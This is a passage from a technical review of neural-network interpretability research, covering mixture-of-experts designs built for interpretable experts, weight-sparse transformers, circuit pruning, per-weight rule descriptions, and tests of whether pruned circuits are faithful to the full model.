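where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The expert measures how far the token's vector points in its read direction aᵢ, and adds a multiple of its write direction bᵢ to the stream. Such an expert is called *rank-one*, because everything it can add lies along one direction. Each layer has 1,024 of them.

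The router compresses the token's vector to 64 dimensions and computes the cosine similarity between the result and each expert's centroid, a learned vector. It selects the experts with the highest similarities, either twelve at once or four in each of three rounds.

Ternovtsii and Bilak call these experts "monosemantic by construction", but the formula does not guarantee this. It also describes one neuron's contribution to an ordinary feed-forward layer. Those neurons have one read direction and one write direction too, and not all of them are monosemantic.

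The read direction limits what the expert measures, but several concepts can affect that measurement. If one concept lies along (1, 0), another along (0, 1), and the read direction is (0.7, 0.7), the expert responds equally to both. Routing helps if it sends only one of the two concepts to the expert, but both can lie near the same centroid. Similarly, a single write direction can raise the scores of several unrelated words.

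Ternovtsii and Bilak's own count is consistent with this. For each of the model's 8,192 experts, they inspected the ten words that its write direction promotes most.

- About 15% of the experts had a single clear category, such as "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".
- About 8% seemed to turn one concept into another, such as verb stems into suffixes.
- About 12% handled very common tokens and formatting symbols.
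- The remaining 65% were moderately polysemantic.

Even the 15% may be too high, because the inspection covered only what an expert promotes. An expert that promotes the names of European capitals could still run in several unrelated contexts.

Ternovtsii and Bilak also compared the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and report that 86% of the experts differed. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because two sets of four experts that share one have an overlap of only one in seven, or 14.3%. In the third round, two of the four experts were the same, giving an overlap of 33.3%. Some difference is also expected in any transformer, because attention has already added information from neighbouring words before the router acts. Wang and colleagues saw something similar for "apple" in gpt-oss-20b.

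The interventions are better evidence that some labels are right. Switching off one expert labelled as temporal lowered the probability of temporal words by 34% on suitable prompts, and switching off a geographic one lowered that of geographic words by 23%. Switching off experts for numbers and for connecting words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected them on the test prompts. Switching off a random expert also had no effect, but this control is weak, since a random expert out of 1,024 would rarely have run. Switching off another expert selected for the same token would have been a better control.

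Steering in the other direction had larger effects. When Ternovtsii and Bilak moved tokens towards the temporal expert's centroid, the probability of temporal words rose by a median factor of about four across 44 prompts.

Similar steering worked with an ordinary linear router. Ternovtsii and Bilak argue that cosine routing still has the advantage of showing an expert's function without test prompts. However, they got their labels mainly from the write directions, which rank-one experts have with either router.

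### Whether the router or the training makes experts specialise

An earlier comparison by the same researchers suggests that the type of router matters little. In *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained matched models with 256 ordinary feed-forward experts per layer. Half the models used a linear router, and the other half routed tokens by their cosine similarity to learned vectors. The models began training with either one or two experts per token before moving to four. The table gives averages over three random starts. Coherence is the similarity between an expert's 20 most typical tokens, as measured by a separate model.

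| Router | Experts per token at the start | Perplexity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 12.45 | 0.361 |
| Cosine | 1 | 12.57 | 0.362 |
| Linear | 2 | 12.57 | 0.325 |
| Cosine | 2 | 12.52 | 0.326 |

Coherence changed by 0.036 when the training schedule was changed and by 0.001 when the router was changed. Ternovtsii and Bilak conclude that specialisation depends mainly on the training recipe, including the schedule and load-balancing method.

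That conclusion rests largely on this one measure. On a closely related measure of cohesion, the linear router scored about 0.02 higher than the cosine router, and the schedule changed the score by only about 0.01. But this second measure barely correlated with language-model judges' ratings of the experts.

The finding that cosine routing does not produce clearer experts is better supported. Three language models rated nearly every expert in two of the models studied, without being told which router each expert came from. They scored the cosine experts 0.12 to 0.18 points higher on a ten-point scale, which was not a statistically significant difference. They classed 44–54% of the experts as specialists in syntax, such as punctuation, suffixes or function words, and 18–37% as specialists in a topic.

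Cosine and linear routers both compare each token with one learned vector per expert. Cosine routing may be slightly easier to inspect, because only the directions of the vectors affect the score.

Learned routing was not essential for rank-one experts. In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report a perplexity of 33.9 with learned centroids, 35.0 with centroids frozen at random values, and 36.0 with a fixed assignment rule. Experts can apparently adapt to whatever tokens they receive.

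The experts' roles also recur only partly when training starts from different random weights. Ternovtsii and Bilak matched each expert with its closest counterpart in a second run, and the pairs shared about five of their top 20 words. The best of 1,024 random candidates would share about one word, so five is well above chance. Their estimate of about 500 times chance is much too high because it uses a single random pair as the baseline.

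### A separate output for each expert

An ordinary mixture adds its experts' outputs together in the same vector, even if the experts have different jobs. *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, November 2026) prevents this within a layer by letting each expert take in the token's whole vector but change only one entry of it. The paper's language models have 768-dimensional vectors and 768 experts per layer, each with eight neurons and one output. The router selects 38 experts, so a layer's experts change 38 entries and leave the other 730 unchanged.

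This constrains an expert's output more than the rank-one design does, but it constrains the input less, because eight neurons can respond to several different patterns. The separation also applies only within the layer, since attention and later experts can mix the entries again.

Mankash and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data generated from 32 hidden causes. The routers in an ordinary mixture and in the new design selected experts according to the cause to about the same degree, but the new design kept the causes much more separate in its output. Specialised routing therefore does not ensure that the layer's output is easy to read.

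For language models, they measured whether each entry of a layer's output has a distinctive description. A language model wrote a description from 20 passages where the entry was large, then scored how well it fitted 20 more. It also scored a description borrowed from another entry. The specificity is (r − q)/(1 − q), where r is the score of the entry's own description and q is the score of the borrowed one.

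| What the descriptions cover | r | q | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output entries, dense model | 0.573 | 0.317 | 0.375 |
| Output entries, ordinary mixture | 0.630 | 0.495 | 0.268 |
| Output entries, wide experts | 0.601 | 0.162 | 0.523 |
| Sparse autoencoder features, dense model | 0.570 | 0.159 | 0.489 |

The ordinary mixture's descriptions fitted their own passages best, but they fitted other entries nearly as well. The wide experts' descriptions were much more distinctive.

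The dense model's output entries are an easy baseline to beat because nothing encourages the model to align concepts with single entries. Randomly rotating the entries left their specificity at 0.375. The comparison omits the dense model's neurons, which researchers study more often than output entries. The sparse autoencoder is a harder baseline, and the wide experts' lead over it was not statistically significant.

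It is also unclear whether separate outputs cause the improvement. Training updates each entry on only about 5% of tokens, and this sparsity might be enough to make its strongest passages distinctive. Testing a dense layer that keeps only its 38 largest outputs would help separate the two explanations.

Mankash and colleagues then traced one prediction. After "A right angle is 90", the model gave "degrees" a probability of 0.715. They found four active entries in different layers with labels such as "measurement numbers", and set all four to zero. The score for "degrees" fell by 1.79, while zeroing random sets of four entries lowered it by no more than 0.148 in 95% of cases.

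But the probability of "degrees" fell only to 0.670. If no other score had changed, it would have fallen to about 0.30, so the scores of competing tokens must have dropped by nearly as much as the score of "degrees". The four entries affect the model's output, but most of their effect is not specific to "degrees".

### Quality and scale

The designs differ in how much prediction quality they give up, and the comparisons are not equally fair.

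| Design | Largest model | Compared with a dense model | Compared with an ordinary mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | 4.1 billion parameters | 0.9 points lower on eight benchmarks at similar total size | No matched comparison |
| MoE-X | 555 million active parameters | Lower perplexity, but with 57% more active parameters | Better on two sets of texts, worse on two |
| Rank-one experts | 85 million parameters | Perplexity 33.9 against 29.4 at equal size, or 34.5 at equal computation | No matched comparison |
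| Wide experts | 274 million parameters | Loss 0.035 nats lower at similar computation | Loss 0.20 nats higher |

The conclusion depends on the baseline. Wide experts do slightly better than a dense model that uses the same computation per token, but much worse than an ordinary mixture. Their loss is 0.20 nats higher than the ordinary mixture's, which makes their perplexity about 22% higher, although the ordinary mixture also had a third more parameters. For rank-one experts, the dense model of equal size used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token, so a dense model with equal computation is the more relevant baseline for a design meant to save computation.

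None of these studies tested its design at the scale of the models in wide use. Monet's largest model trained on 100 billion tokens, about a fiftieth as many as OLMoE, which is itself small by current standards. Monet's benchmark deficit was 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9 points at its three sizes, with no clear trend. The evidence on rank-one experts and cosine routing comes from much smaller models trained mainly on Wikipedia articles. Ternovtsii and Bilak caution that larger models might have more polysemantic experts and respond differently to steering.

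## Training a model with most weights fixed at zero

Weight-sparse models have no router, and training fixes which of their weights are zero. Gao and colleagues trained such models on Python code. The models are transformers much like GPT-2, usually with eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Most earlier work on sparse training aimed to make models smaller or reduce the computation they need. A recent paper with the same aim, *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), reports that sparse models matched the accuracy of dense ones with 8 to 10 times fewer arithmetic operations in training. Gao and colleagues instead used far more computation to get a model whose connections people could trace.

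### The training step

Each training step has two parts.

1. The optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, updates every weight, including those that were zero.
2. In every matrix, the weights that are largest in absolute value keep their new values, and all the others become zero. The fraction kept is the same in each matrix.

Suppose only two of the five weights in a small matrix can be nonzero, and the weights are currently 0.90, −0.05, 0, 0 and 0. The optimiser changes them to 0.88, −0.04, 0.03, 0.06 and −0.01. The second part of the step keeps 0.88 and 0.06 and sets the rest to zero, so the fourth weight replaces the second.

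All weights are allowed to be nonzero at the start of training. The number allowed then falls steadily until it reaches its target halfway through training (80% of the way through for the largest and sparsest models), where it stays. Gao and colleagues also had to raise the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates, as the number of nonzero weights fell. Otherwise, lowering the number gradually gave no benefit.

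The limit covers biases (constants added to a layer's sums) and token embeddings as well as the main matrices. The one exempt part is a dense table with a score for every pair of consecutive tokens. The model adds the current token's row to its final scores, so the sparse weights don't have to store which token usually follows which. The table is easy to interpret, but with a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens it has 4.2 million entries, which is large compared with the models' nonzero weights, which number at most in the tens of millions.

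Activations are mildly sparse too. The model usually zeroes all but the largest quarter of the values wherever a layer reads from the residual stream, computes neurons or attention values, or writes its result back. Unlike the zero weights, these zeros change with the input. Some activation sparsity improved the models, but too much made them predict worse without making them interpretable enough to compensate.

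### Why few connections discourage superposition

A concept can occupy a single entry of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call a channel, or a direction spread over many channels. A concept with its own channel takes one weight to write and one more in each neuron that reads it. A concept spread evenly over 100 channels takes 100 weights to write and another 100 in each neuron that reads it accurately. Superposition relies on such spread-out directions, which are hard to fit into a model with only a few connections per neuron. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary by the same researchers, describes a network in which each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

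Zeros do not count towards the limit, so developers can also make the model much wider without adding nonzero weights. A wider model has more channels, so concepts have less need to share them.

However, two concepts that never occur together can still share a channel without needing extra weights, if one uses its positive values and the other its negative values, like the opposite pairs in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The quote-closing circuit described below does this.

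Researchers now dispute how badly dense models need such a remedy. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that researchers had misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons and superposition. Cammarata counts about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL as having one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In 2023 Cammarata managed to interpret only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything* (2026), quotes an estimate of about 90% for Qwen3-32B but cautions that it is not directly comparable with the 1.7%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that knowing some of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture. Even if Cammarata is right, the connections of a neuron in a dense model would still be hard to trace because it has thousands of nonzero weights.

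### Which weights exist and which ones matter

The list of nonzero weights is the same for every token, whether the model is closing a string or starting a loop in code. In a model with ten million nonzero weights, the list has ten million entries, though most of those weights probably have no noticeable effect on any given token.

With a fixed list, though, someone who works out what a weight does could reuse the explanation on other inputs. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calls weights the most natural global components of a network, since each one describes how one unit directly affects another in every context. Superposition makes a dense model's weights hard to read this way, so reusing explanations depends on weight-sparse training reducing superposition enough.

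Sparse activations provide a different kind of list, in which the contributing neurons change with the input. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories. Each of its feed-forward layers has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight largest values on each token and sets the rest to exactly zero.

These neurons were also fairly easy to describe. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from passages that don't with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of the 15 prompts tested, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to keep 95% of the predicted token's probability, and the median across all 15 was 12. But each neuron can read from and write to all 256 channels of the residual stream, so tracing how one neuron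 affects another may involve many small weights.

By contrast, the connections in Gao and colleagues' models are few enough to trace, but finding the ones that matter takes a further step.

### Pruning the model for a task

Pruning then searches for the smallest part of the model that can still do a given task. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of Python code. In one, it closes a string with a single or double quotation mark. In another, it follows a variable's name with ".add" or "+=", depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

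Pruning works on *nodes*. A node is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. An *edge* is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. A neuron that reads from one channel and writes to one channel therefore forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

Each node i gets a learned number τᵢ between −1 and 1, which acts as a switch. If xᵢ is the node's normal value and mᵢ is its average over the training text, pruning in effect replaces xᵢ with

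H(τᵢ) · xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ)) · mᵢ

where H is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones. Switching a node off therefore mean-ablates it. The model's weights do not change. Only the switches learn, by minimising

task cross-entropy + c · (number of nodes switched on)

where the constant c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Since H is flat everywhere except at its jump, its true gradient gives the search no direction. The algorithm therefore uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve when it computes updates.

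Finally, the procedure adjusts the number of nodes until the loss on the task just reaches a target, normally 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 86% for the correct continuation. It also rescales and shifts the model's final scores, because pruned models are often overconfident or underconfident. Gao and colleagues are unsure whether this correction is justified in general. The search is sensitive to its settings, so they ran it 256 times for each combination of model and task.

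The switches are the same at every token and for every example of the task, so the resulting circuit covers closing strings in general and does not show which parts mattered for a particular string. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this task-level circuit discovery and distinguishes it from query-level discovery, which looks for the circuit behind the output on a single prompt.

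### How much smaller the circuits are

Gao and colleagues compared a weight-sparse model with a dense one that had the same loss on general Python code. At any given target loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's, averaged over the tasks.

Some of this difference probably comes from measuring a circuit's size by its number of edges. Suppose a circuit contains ten neurons and the ten channels they read from. It would have about 100 edges in a dense model, where nearly every weight between them is nonzero, but might have 20 in a sparse model. Pruning removes nodes rather than individual edges, so the dense circuit's total includes any weights between its nodes that have a negligible effect. Gao and colleagues say that pruning edges directly would be better.

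Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, ran a replication that measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges, using similar models trained on simple stories. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three English tasks, both of which involved matching pronouns to names. On the third, deciding whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori also doubts that pruned circuits always reflect what the full model computes.

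Keeping a circuit and ablating everything else shows that it is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, ablating only the circuit, and the model's performance on the task collapsed. This shows that the circuit as a whole is necessary, but not that every node in it is.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed total size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes its circuits smaller and its predictions better. The wider model can do everything the narrower one can, and each of its neurons has fewer connections.

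A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has more possible positions for them, and those positions carry information. Specifying which million weights out of 100 million are nonzero takes about 8.1 million bits, while specifying a million out of a billion takes about 11.4 million. Longer training improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger.

### How a model closes a quotation mark

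The clearest circuit handles code such as `print("hello"`, where the model has to close the string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An attention head multiplies a *query* from the current token by a *key* from each earlier token. The result determines how much information, called the *value*, the head takes from that earlier token.

1. The embedding of the opening token records a single quotation mark in one residual channel and a double one in another.
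2. Two neurons in the first feed-forward layer combine these channels. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark and so detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. At the point where the string should close, a head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal as its key, so it attends mainly to the opening mark.
4. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there as its value. A positive result raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative one raises the score of the single mark.

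Some invented numbers show how steps 3 and 4 work. Suppose the query is 1 and there are 20 earlier tokens. The opening mark has a key of 6 and the other 19 tokens have keys of 0. The softmax gives the opening mark a share of e⁶/(e⁶ + 19), or about 0.955, so the text inside the string has little effect. If the value is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 for all other tokens, the head outputs +0.955 or −0.955, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

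The query comes from the nearly constant attention channel described earlier, so it needs no information about the current token.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components are the two neurons, the channel that carries the query and key, and the channel that carries the value. Together they have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. In a dense model with 2,048 residual channels, two neurons alone would have 8,192 weights. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could work out this circuit from the weights, without examples of the task. That person would also have to understand the other 32 edges, which may serve other behaviours or change the same signals in other kinds of text.

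Some of the circuit's nodes keep their meaning outside the task. Throughout the training text, one channel that the head writes to is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones, and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this channel as a good example, and not all the nodes are as consistent.

Gao and colleagues analysed this circuit and two others by hand, choosing tasks that looked simple and spending about a day on each. Another of the three tracks whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token where the code first gives it a value. When the name appears later, a second head uses the copied name to find that token and copies the type from it. The seven attention channels involved have 100 edges, and the six channels of a circuit that counts brackets have 283. They expect both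 circuits to be difficult to understand without examples of the task.

### What the zeros cost

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a model with ten million nonzero weights has ten billion weights in total, and ordinary matrix multiplication processes all of them.

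Skipping the zeros is difficult on current hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's more flexible units. Gao and colleagues found that the flexible units were the better choice only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero. A count of arithmetic operations, like the one in *When Data Is Scarce*, does not include this slowdown.

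Training is also inefficient because the optimiser computes gradients and keeps running averages for all the weights, including the zeros, which might need to become nonzero again. Because sparsity increases gradually, the matrices are far from sparse early in training. Gao and colleagues think better software could reduce the efficiency gap, but that weight-sparse models can never run as efficiently as dense ones, even on specially designed chips.

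Size is the other main limit. Gao and colleagues have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. The version of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, still lists this as a challenge, as do Barez and colleagues in November 2026. OLMoE, by comparison, uses 1.28 billion parameters per token. Gao writes in a post about the work that the method will probably never produce frontier models directly. The aim is a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

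Gao and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why some nodes are still polysemantic even in these small models. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may always be worth having, or the models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels and large sparse autoencoders have millions of features.

A node's exact value can matter as well. One node in the bracket-counting circuit has a different value for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. To test how common this is, the researchers forced every node in a circuit to take one of only two values. Many circuits still worked, but among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights were generally less affected. So although more sparsity gives smaller circuits, their nodes may be harder to describe as simply on or off.

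### Cheaper ways to get sparse weights

OpenAI sees two ways around the extra compute that sparse training requires: train sparse models more efficiently, or extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. Progress on the first has been modest. Drori's training code runs about three times as fast as the original. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe another of Drori's models, which combines a sparse core with a dense output layer and loses less prediction quality than a fully sparse model. Sparse activations may require a smaller increase in model size than sparse weights. In Korznikov and colleagues' small models, cutting the number of active neurons per layer from 64 to 8 required layers only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

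For the second way, Gao and colleagues made a preliminary attempt by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned translations between them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) adapts a trained model directly and preserves its original loss. But it makes the attention patterns sparse rather than the weights, so that each token takes information from fewer others.

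*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) produces sparse weights from a trained model. It approximates each dense matrix W as a product AB, where most entries of A and B are zero. Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few channels and writes to a few others. The method chooses A and B so that the output of AB is close to that of W on a sample of real activations.

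When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 Small in this way, the errors built up, so they trained the nonzero entries further. The resulting model had about the same loss as one they had trained from scratch with sparse weights.

| Method | Tokens used | Nonzero weights | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 26.8 million | 3.90 |
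| Sparse factors with further training | 20.6 million | 26.8 million | 3.44 |
| Sparse training from scratch | 2,884 million | 26.8 million | 3.45 |

The factored model used less than 1% as many tokens, although this leaves out GPT-2's original training. The models compared are also much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' best models. About 32% of the weights are nonzero, so a neuron reading from GPT-2 Small's 768 channels would have around 240 nonzero input weights in the model trained from scratch. It is unclear whether factoring would work as well if only one weight in 100 or 1,000 were nonzero.

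The two models had circuits of similar size on two of four tasks. On the other two, ablating the factored model's circuits reduced performance, while ablating those of the model trained from scratch did little or no damage. Yan and colleagues have also factored a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a far larger model than anyone has trained with Gao and colleagues' method. They caution against assuming that each unit is independent or has a single meaning. The zeros in A and B are the same for every input, so finding a circuit still required ranking the units separately for each task.

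## Whether the remaining weights explain behaviour on actual inputs

A list of a weight-sparse model's nonzero weights does not show which ones matter on a particular input. Two studies from 2026 address this problem. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim look for all the text on which each weight matters. Drori checks whether the small circuit that pruning finds for a given task works the way the full model does.

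### Writing a rule for one weight

A weight that helps with one task may do something else in other text. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore use a four-step procedure to look for a description of each weight that holds across the whole training distribution.

1. Delete the weight and measure the KL divergence at every token, as described earlier.
2. Collect the tokens with the largest divergences, enough to make up 90% of the total, with eight tokens of context on either side.
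3. Have a language model read these passages and write 100 candidate rules. Each rule is a short Python function that should return "true" at the tokens where the weight matters.
4. Score every rule by ablation and keep the best one.

For one weight in Gao and colleagues' Python model, the best rule is true when the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, the researchers delete the weight everywhere and then restore it only at the tokens where the rule is true. Let L₀ be the intact model's cross-entropy, L₁ its cross-entropy with the weight deleted everywhere, L_rule its cross-entropy with the weight restored where the rule is true, and L_rest its cross-entropy with the weight restored everywhere else. Then

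recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_rest − L₀)/(L₁ − L₀)

score = the smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose that deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule is true lowers the loss to 2.3402, so the recovery is 0.8. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3409, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, which here is the smaller of 0.8 and 0.9, or 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and is true at no more than half of all tokens.

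The limit of one half is essential because a rule that is always true gets a perfect score. A rule that is true at a random half of all tokens would score about 0.5, well short of the threshold. The inverse adds less protection than it seems to. If deleting a weight at one token affected only that token's prediction, recovery and inverse would always sum to 1, so the inverse would add no information. In the published examples they sum to about 1 (0.94 and 0.07 for one weight, 0.34 and 0.65 for another).

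A bigger weakness is that the score uses the net change in loss. If a weight lowers the average loss by 0.0003 nats through its effect on some tokens and raises it by 0.0002 through its effect on others, deleting the weight raises the average loss by only 0.0001 nats. A rule that picks out all the affected tokens scores 1, but one that picks out only the tokens where the weight helps scores 3, so the procedure would rank the less complete rule higher. Such weights may be common. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports that, in a one-layer dense model, a single weight typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

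### How many weights have a reliable rule

A language model that reads enough passages can find a pattern that holds only in those passages. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore divided their text into 12 parts. They used one part to write and choose the rules, another for a single check on new text, and the remaining ten for a stricter check. To pass the stricter check, a rule's average score over the ten parts had to be at least 0.75 and reliably higher than the score of an uninformative rule.

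They tested two weight-sparse models and two dense ones, sampling nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers. Drori's sparse and dense models share an architecture and were trained on the same simple stories. Pythia-70m is a small dense model trained on the Pile. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed.

| Model | Same text | One new text | Ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
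| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori, dense | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The last column is the best guide because chance affects it least. The cleanest comparison is between Drori's two models, where the sparse model's rate is over six times the dense model's.

According to the paper's abstract, 12–31% of a sparse model's weights have a short description. The paper does not derive this range, and it matches no column in the table. Each end of the range lies between one of the two sparse models' rate on ten new texts and the same model's rate on one. The abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates on one new text.

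The stricter check may not explain all of the fall from 35.3% to 15.0% in Gao and colleagues' model. The reported standard errors imply a sample of about 150 weights for the first figure and about 440 for the second, so the two figures probably describe different sets of weights.

Changing the language model that writes the rules also changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, and stronger language models found rules for more weights. The four transformers ranked in the same order each time, so the gap between sparse and dense models is much better supported than any particular percentage.

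Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation if one counts the zeros. This is true but not very informative, because about 99% of the weights in Gao and colleagues' model are zero. The figure would be about that high even if nobody could explain any of the nonzero weights.

### What the rules describe

Most of the rules are very simple. The most common kind checks whether the current token belongs to a short list, and few rules depend on tokens more than two or three positions away.

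A list can contain unrelated tokens. One of the paper's examples is a rule that is true for the fragments "th", "ode" and "b", so a weight can pass without having a single describable function. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) report in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that one neuron in Gao and colleagues' model has its largest positive values on the Python keyword "for" and its largest negative values on the function name "sorted". A weight that carries this neuron's value could matter in both places, and a rule that listed both words could describe it.

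A rule also predicts when a weight matters without explaining what the weight does in those cases. Looking at all the weights of one neuron can partly explain this. In Drori's sparse model, one neuron with 86 nonzero input weights is strongly positive on verbs of speech such as "whispered" and strongly negative on "is" and "are". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined the 20 weights with the largest effects and found that six raise the neuron's value on verbs of speech, three lower it on verbs of thought such as "believed", and seven respond to commas and full stops. The neuron's value alone would not reveal these separate contributions. The other 66 weights had effects too small to measure.

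### The weights without a rule

On the strict test, 85% of the nonzero weights in one sparse model and 90% in the other have no reliable rule. There are at least three possible reasons, and each has different implications for whether these models can be interpreted weight by weight.

Some weights have no measurable effect on the average loss, so a list of the weights that matter could probably leave them out. *Characterizing interference weights* suggests that a model can have many such weights. The paper rewrote a one-layer model as a much larger set of direct connections between tokens, features and outputs, and found that removing the least effective 70% of these connections raised the loss by only 0.01 nats. The share could be much lower in a sparse model, however, because weight-sparse training should already have removed many weak weights.

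Weak effects cannot be the only reason that many weights lack a robust rule. In the sparse models, deleting some weights changes the loss by at least 0.0001 nats, so those weights matter on some inputs, yet only about a quarter of them have a robust rule.

Some of those weights may have a simple role that the rules cannot express. A Python function that reads nearby tokens cannot easily test whether a phrase refers to a person, or keep track of a string that opened 30 tokens ago. One weight in the quote-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quotation mark while the string is still open. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use the previous eight tokens. Richer rules would probably explain more weights, so the reported rates partly reflect the limits of the method.

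The last possibility is that a weight really does take part in many unrelated computations. In that case no short rule would explain it, however rich the language. The study cannot establish how many of the unexplained weights are like this.

### From rules to a list for one token

With a complete set of rules, one could narrow the fixed list of nonzero weights, for each token, to those whose rules are true. For the word "import", the list would include the weight described above and leave out those that respond only to digits.

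Such a list would currently have large gaps, because many weights have no reliable rule and could be active or inactive on any given token. The main sample also contained no attention weights.

The listed weights might not be enough to produce the output either. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested each rule with all the other weights in place, so redundant weights would seem not to matter. A passing rule can also miss up to a quarter of its weight's effect, and these errors could add up over thousands of weights. The study did not apply all the rules at once and measure the loss, which would test this directly.

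### A small circuit for a nonsensical task

Pruning avoids this problem because it removes many parts of the model together. Drori used it to find circuits in three sparse models and one dense model, all with two layers. Between one in 64 and one in 500 of the sparse models' weights were nonzero. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one, but the comparison is rough because the number of nonzero weights ranged from 0.5 million to 1.4 million.

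The circuits also looked easy to interpret. But earlier studies had found that a network with random weights could perform image tasks after similar methods masked parts of it. Its weights had not been trained, so the search for a good mask must have created the ability. Drori suspected that pruning could also create abilities in a trained language model.

One of the three tasks was to predict the right pronoun, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori replaced the pronouns with nonsensical answers, so that the model had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when rita went to the woods, when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05 nats, which corresponds to a probability of over 95% for the nonsensical answer. The ordinary task needed about ten nodes for a similar loss.

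Drori finds the difference in size somewhat reassuring, but 30 nodes is still very few. The nonsensical task uses something the model has learned, since the circuit has to distinguish male from female names. But the model had no reason to learn to connect that distinction to "is" and "when". The search probably succeeds because it has so many combinations to choose from. Even a model with 1,000 nodes would have about 2 × 10⁵⁷ possible sets of 30. A small circuit with a low loss is therefore weak evidence that the full model performs a task the same way, unless the circuit is much smaller than those for comparable nonsensical tasks.

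### Circuits that work differently from the full model

The circuit for the ordinary pronoun task shows how a pruned circuit can misrepresent the full model. In the full model, the circuit's one attention head attends strongly from the last token to the name, which is a sensible way to choose the pronoun. The pruned circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to all tokens. It still works because the remaining value nodes have large activations on names and activations close to zero on everything else, so averaging over the whole sentence mostly picks up the name.

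Someone who read this circuit would conclude that the head averages over the text, when it actually looks for the name. Gao and colleagues' reverse test, which ablates only the circuit, might not reveal the mistake, because removing the value nodes would probably damage the full model, which also needs the information they carry.

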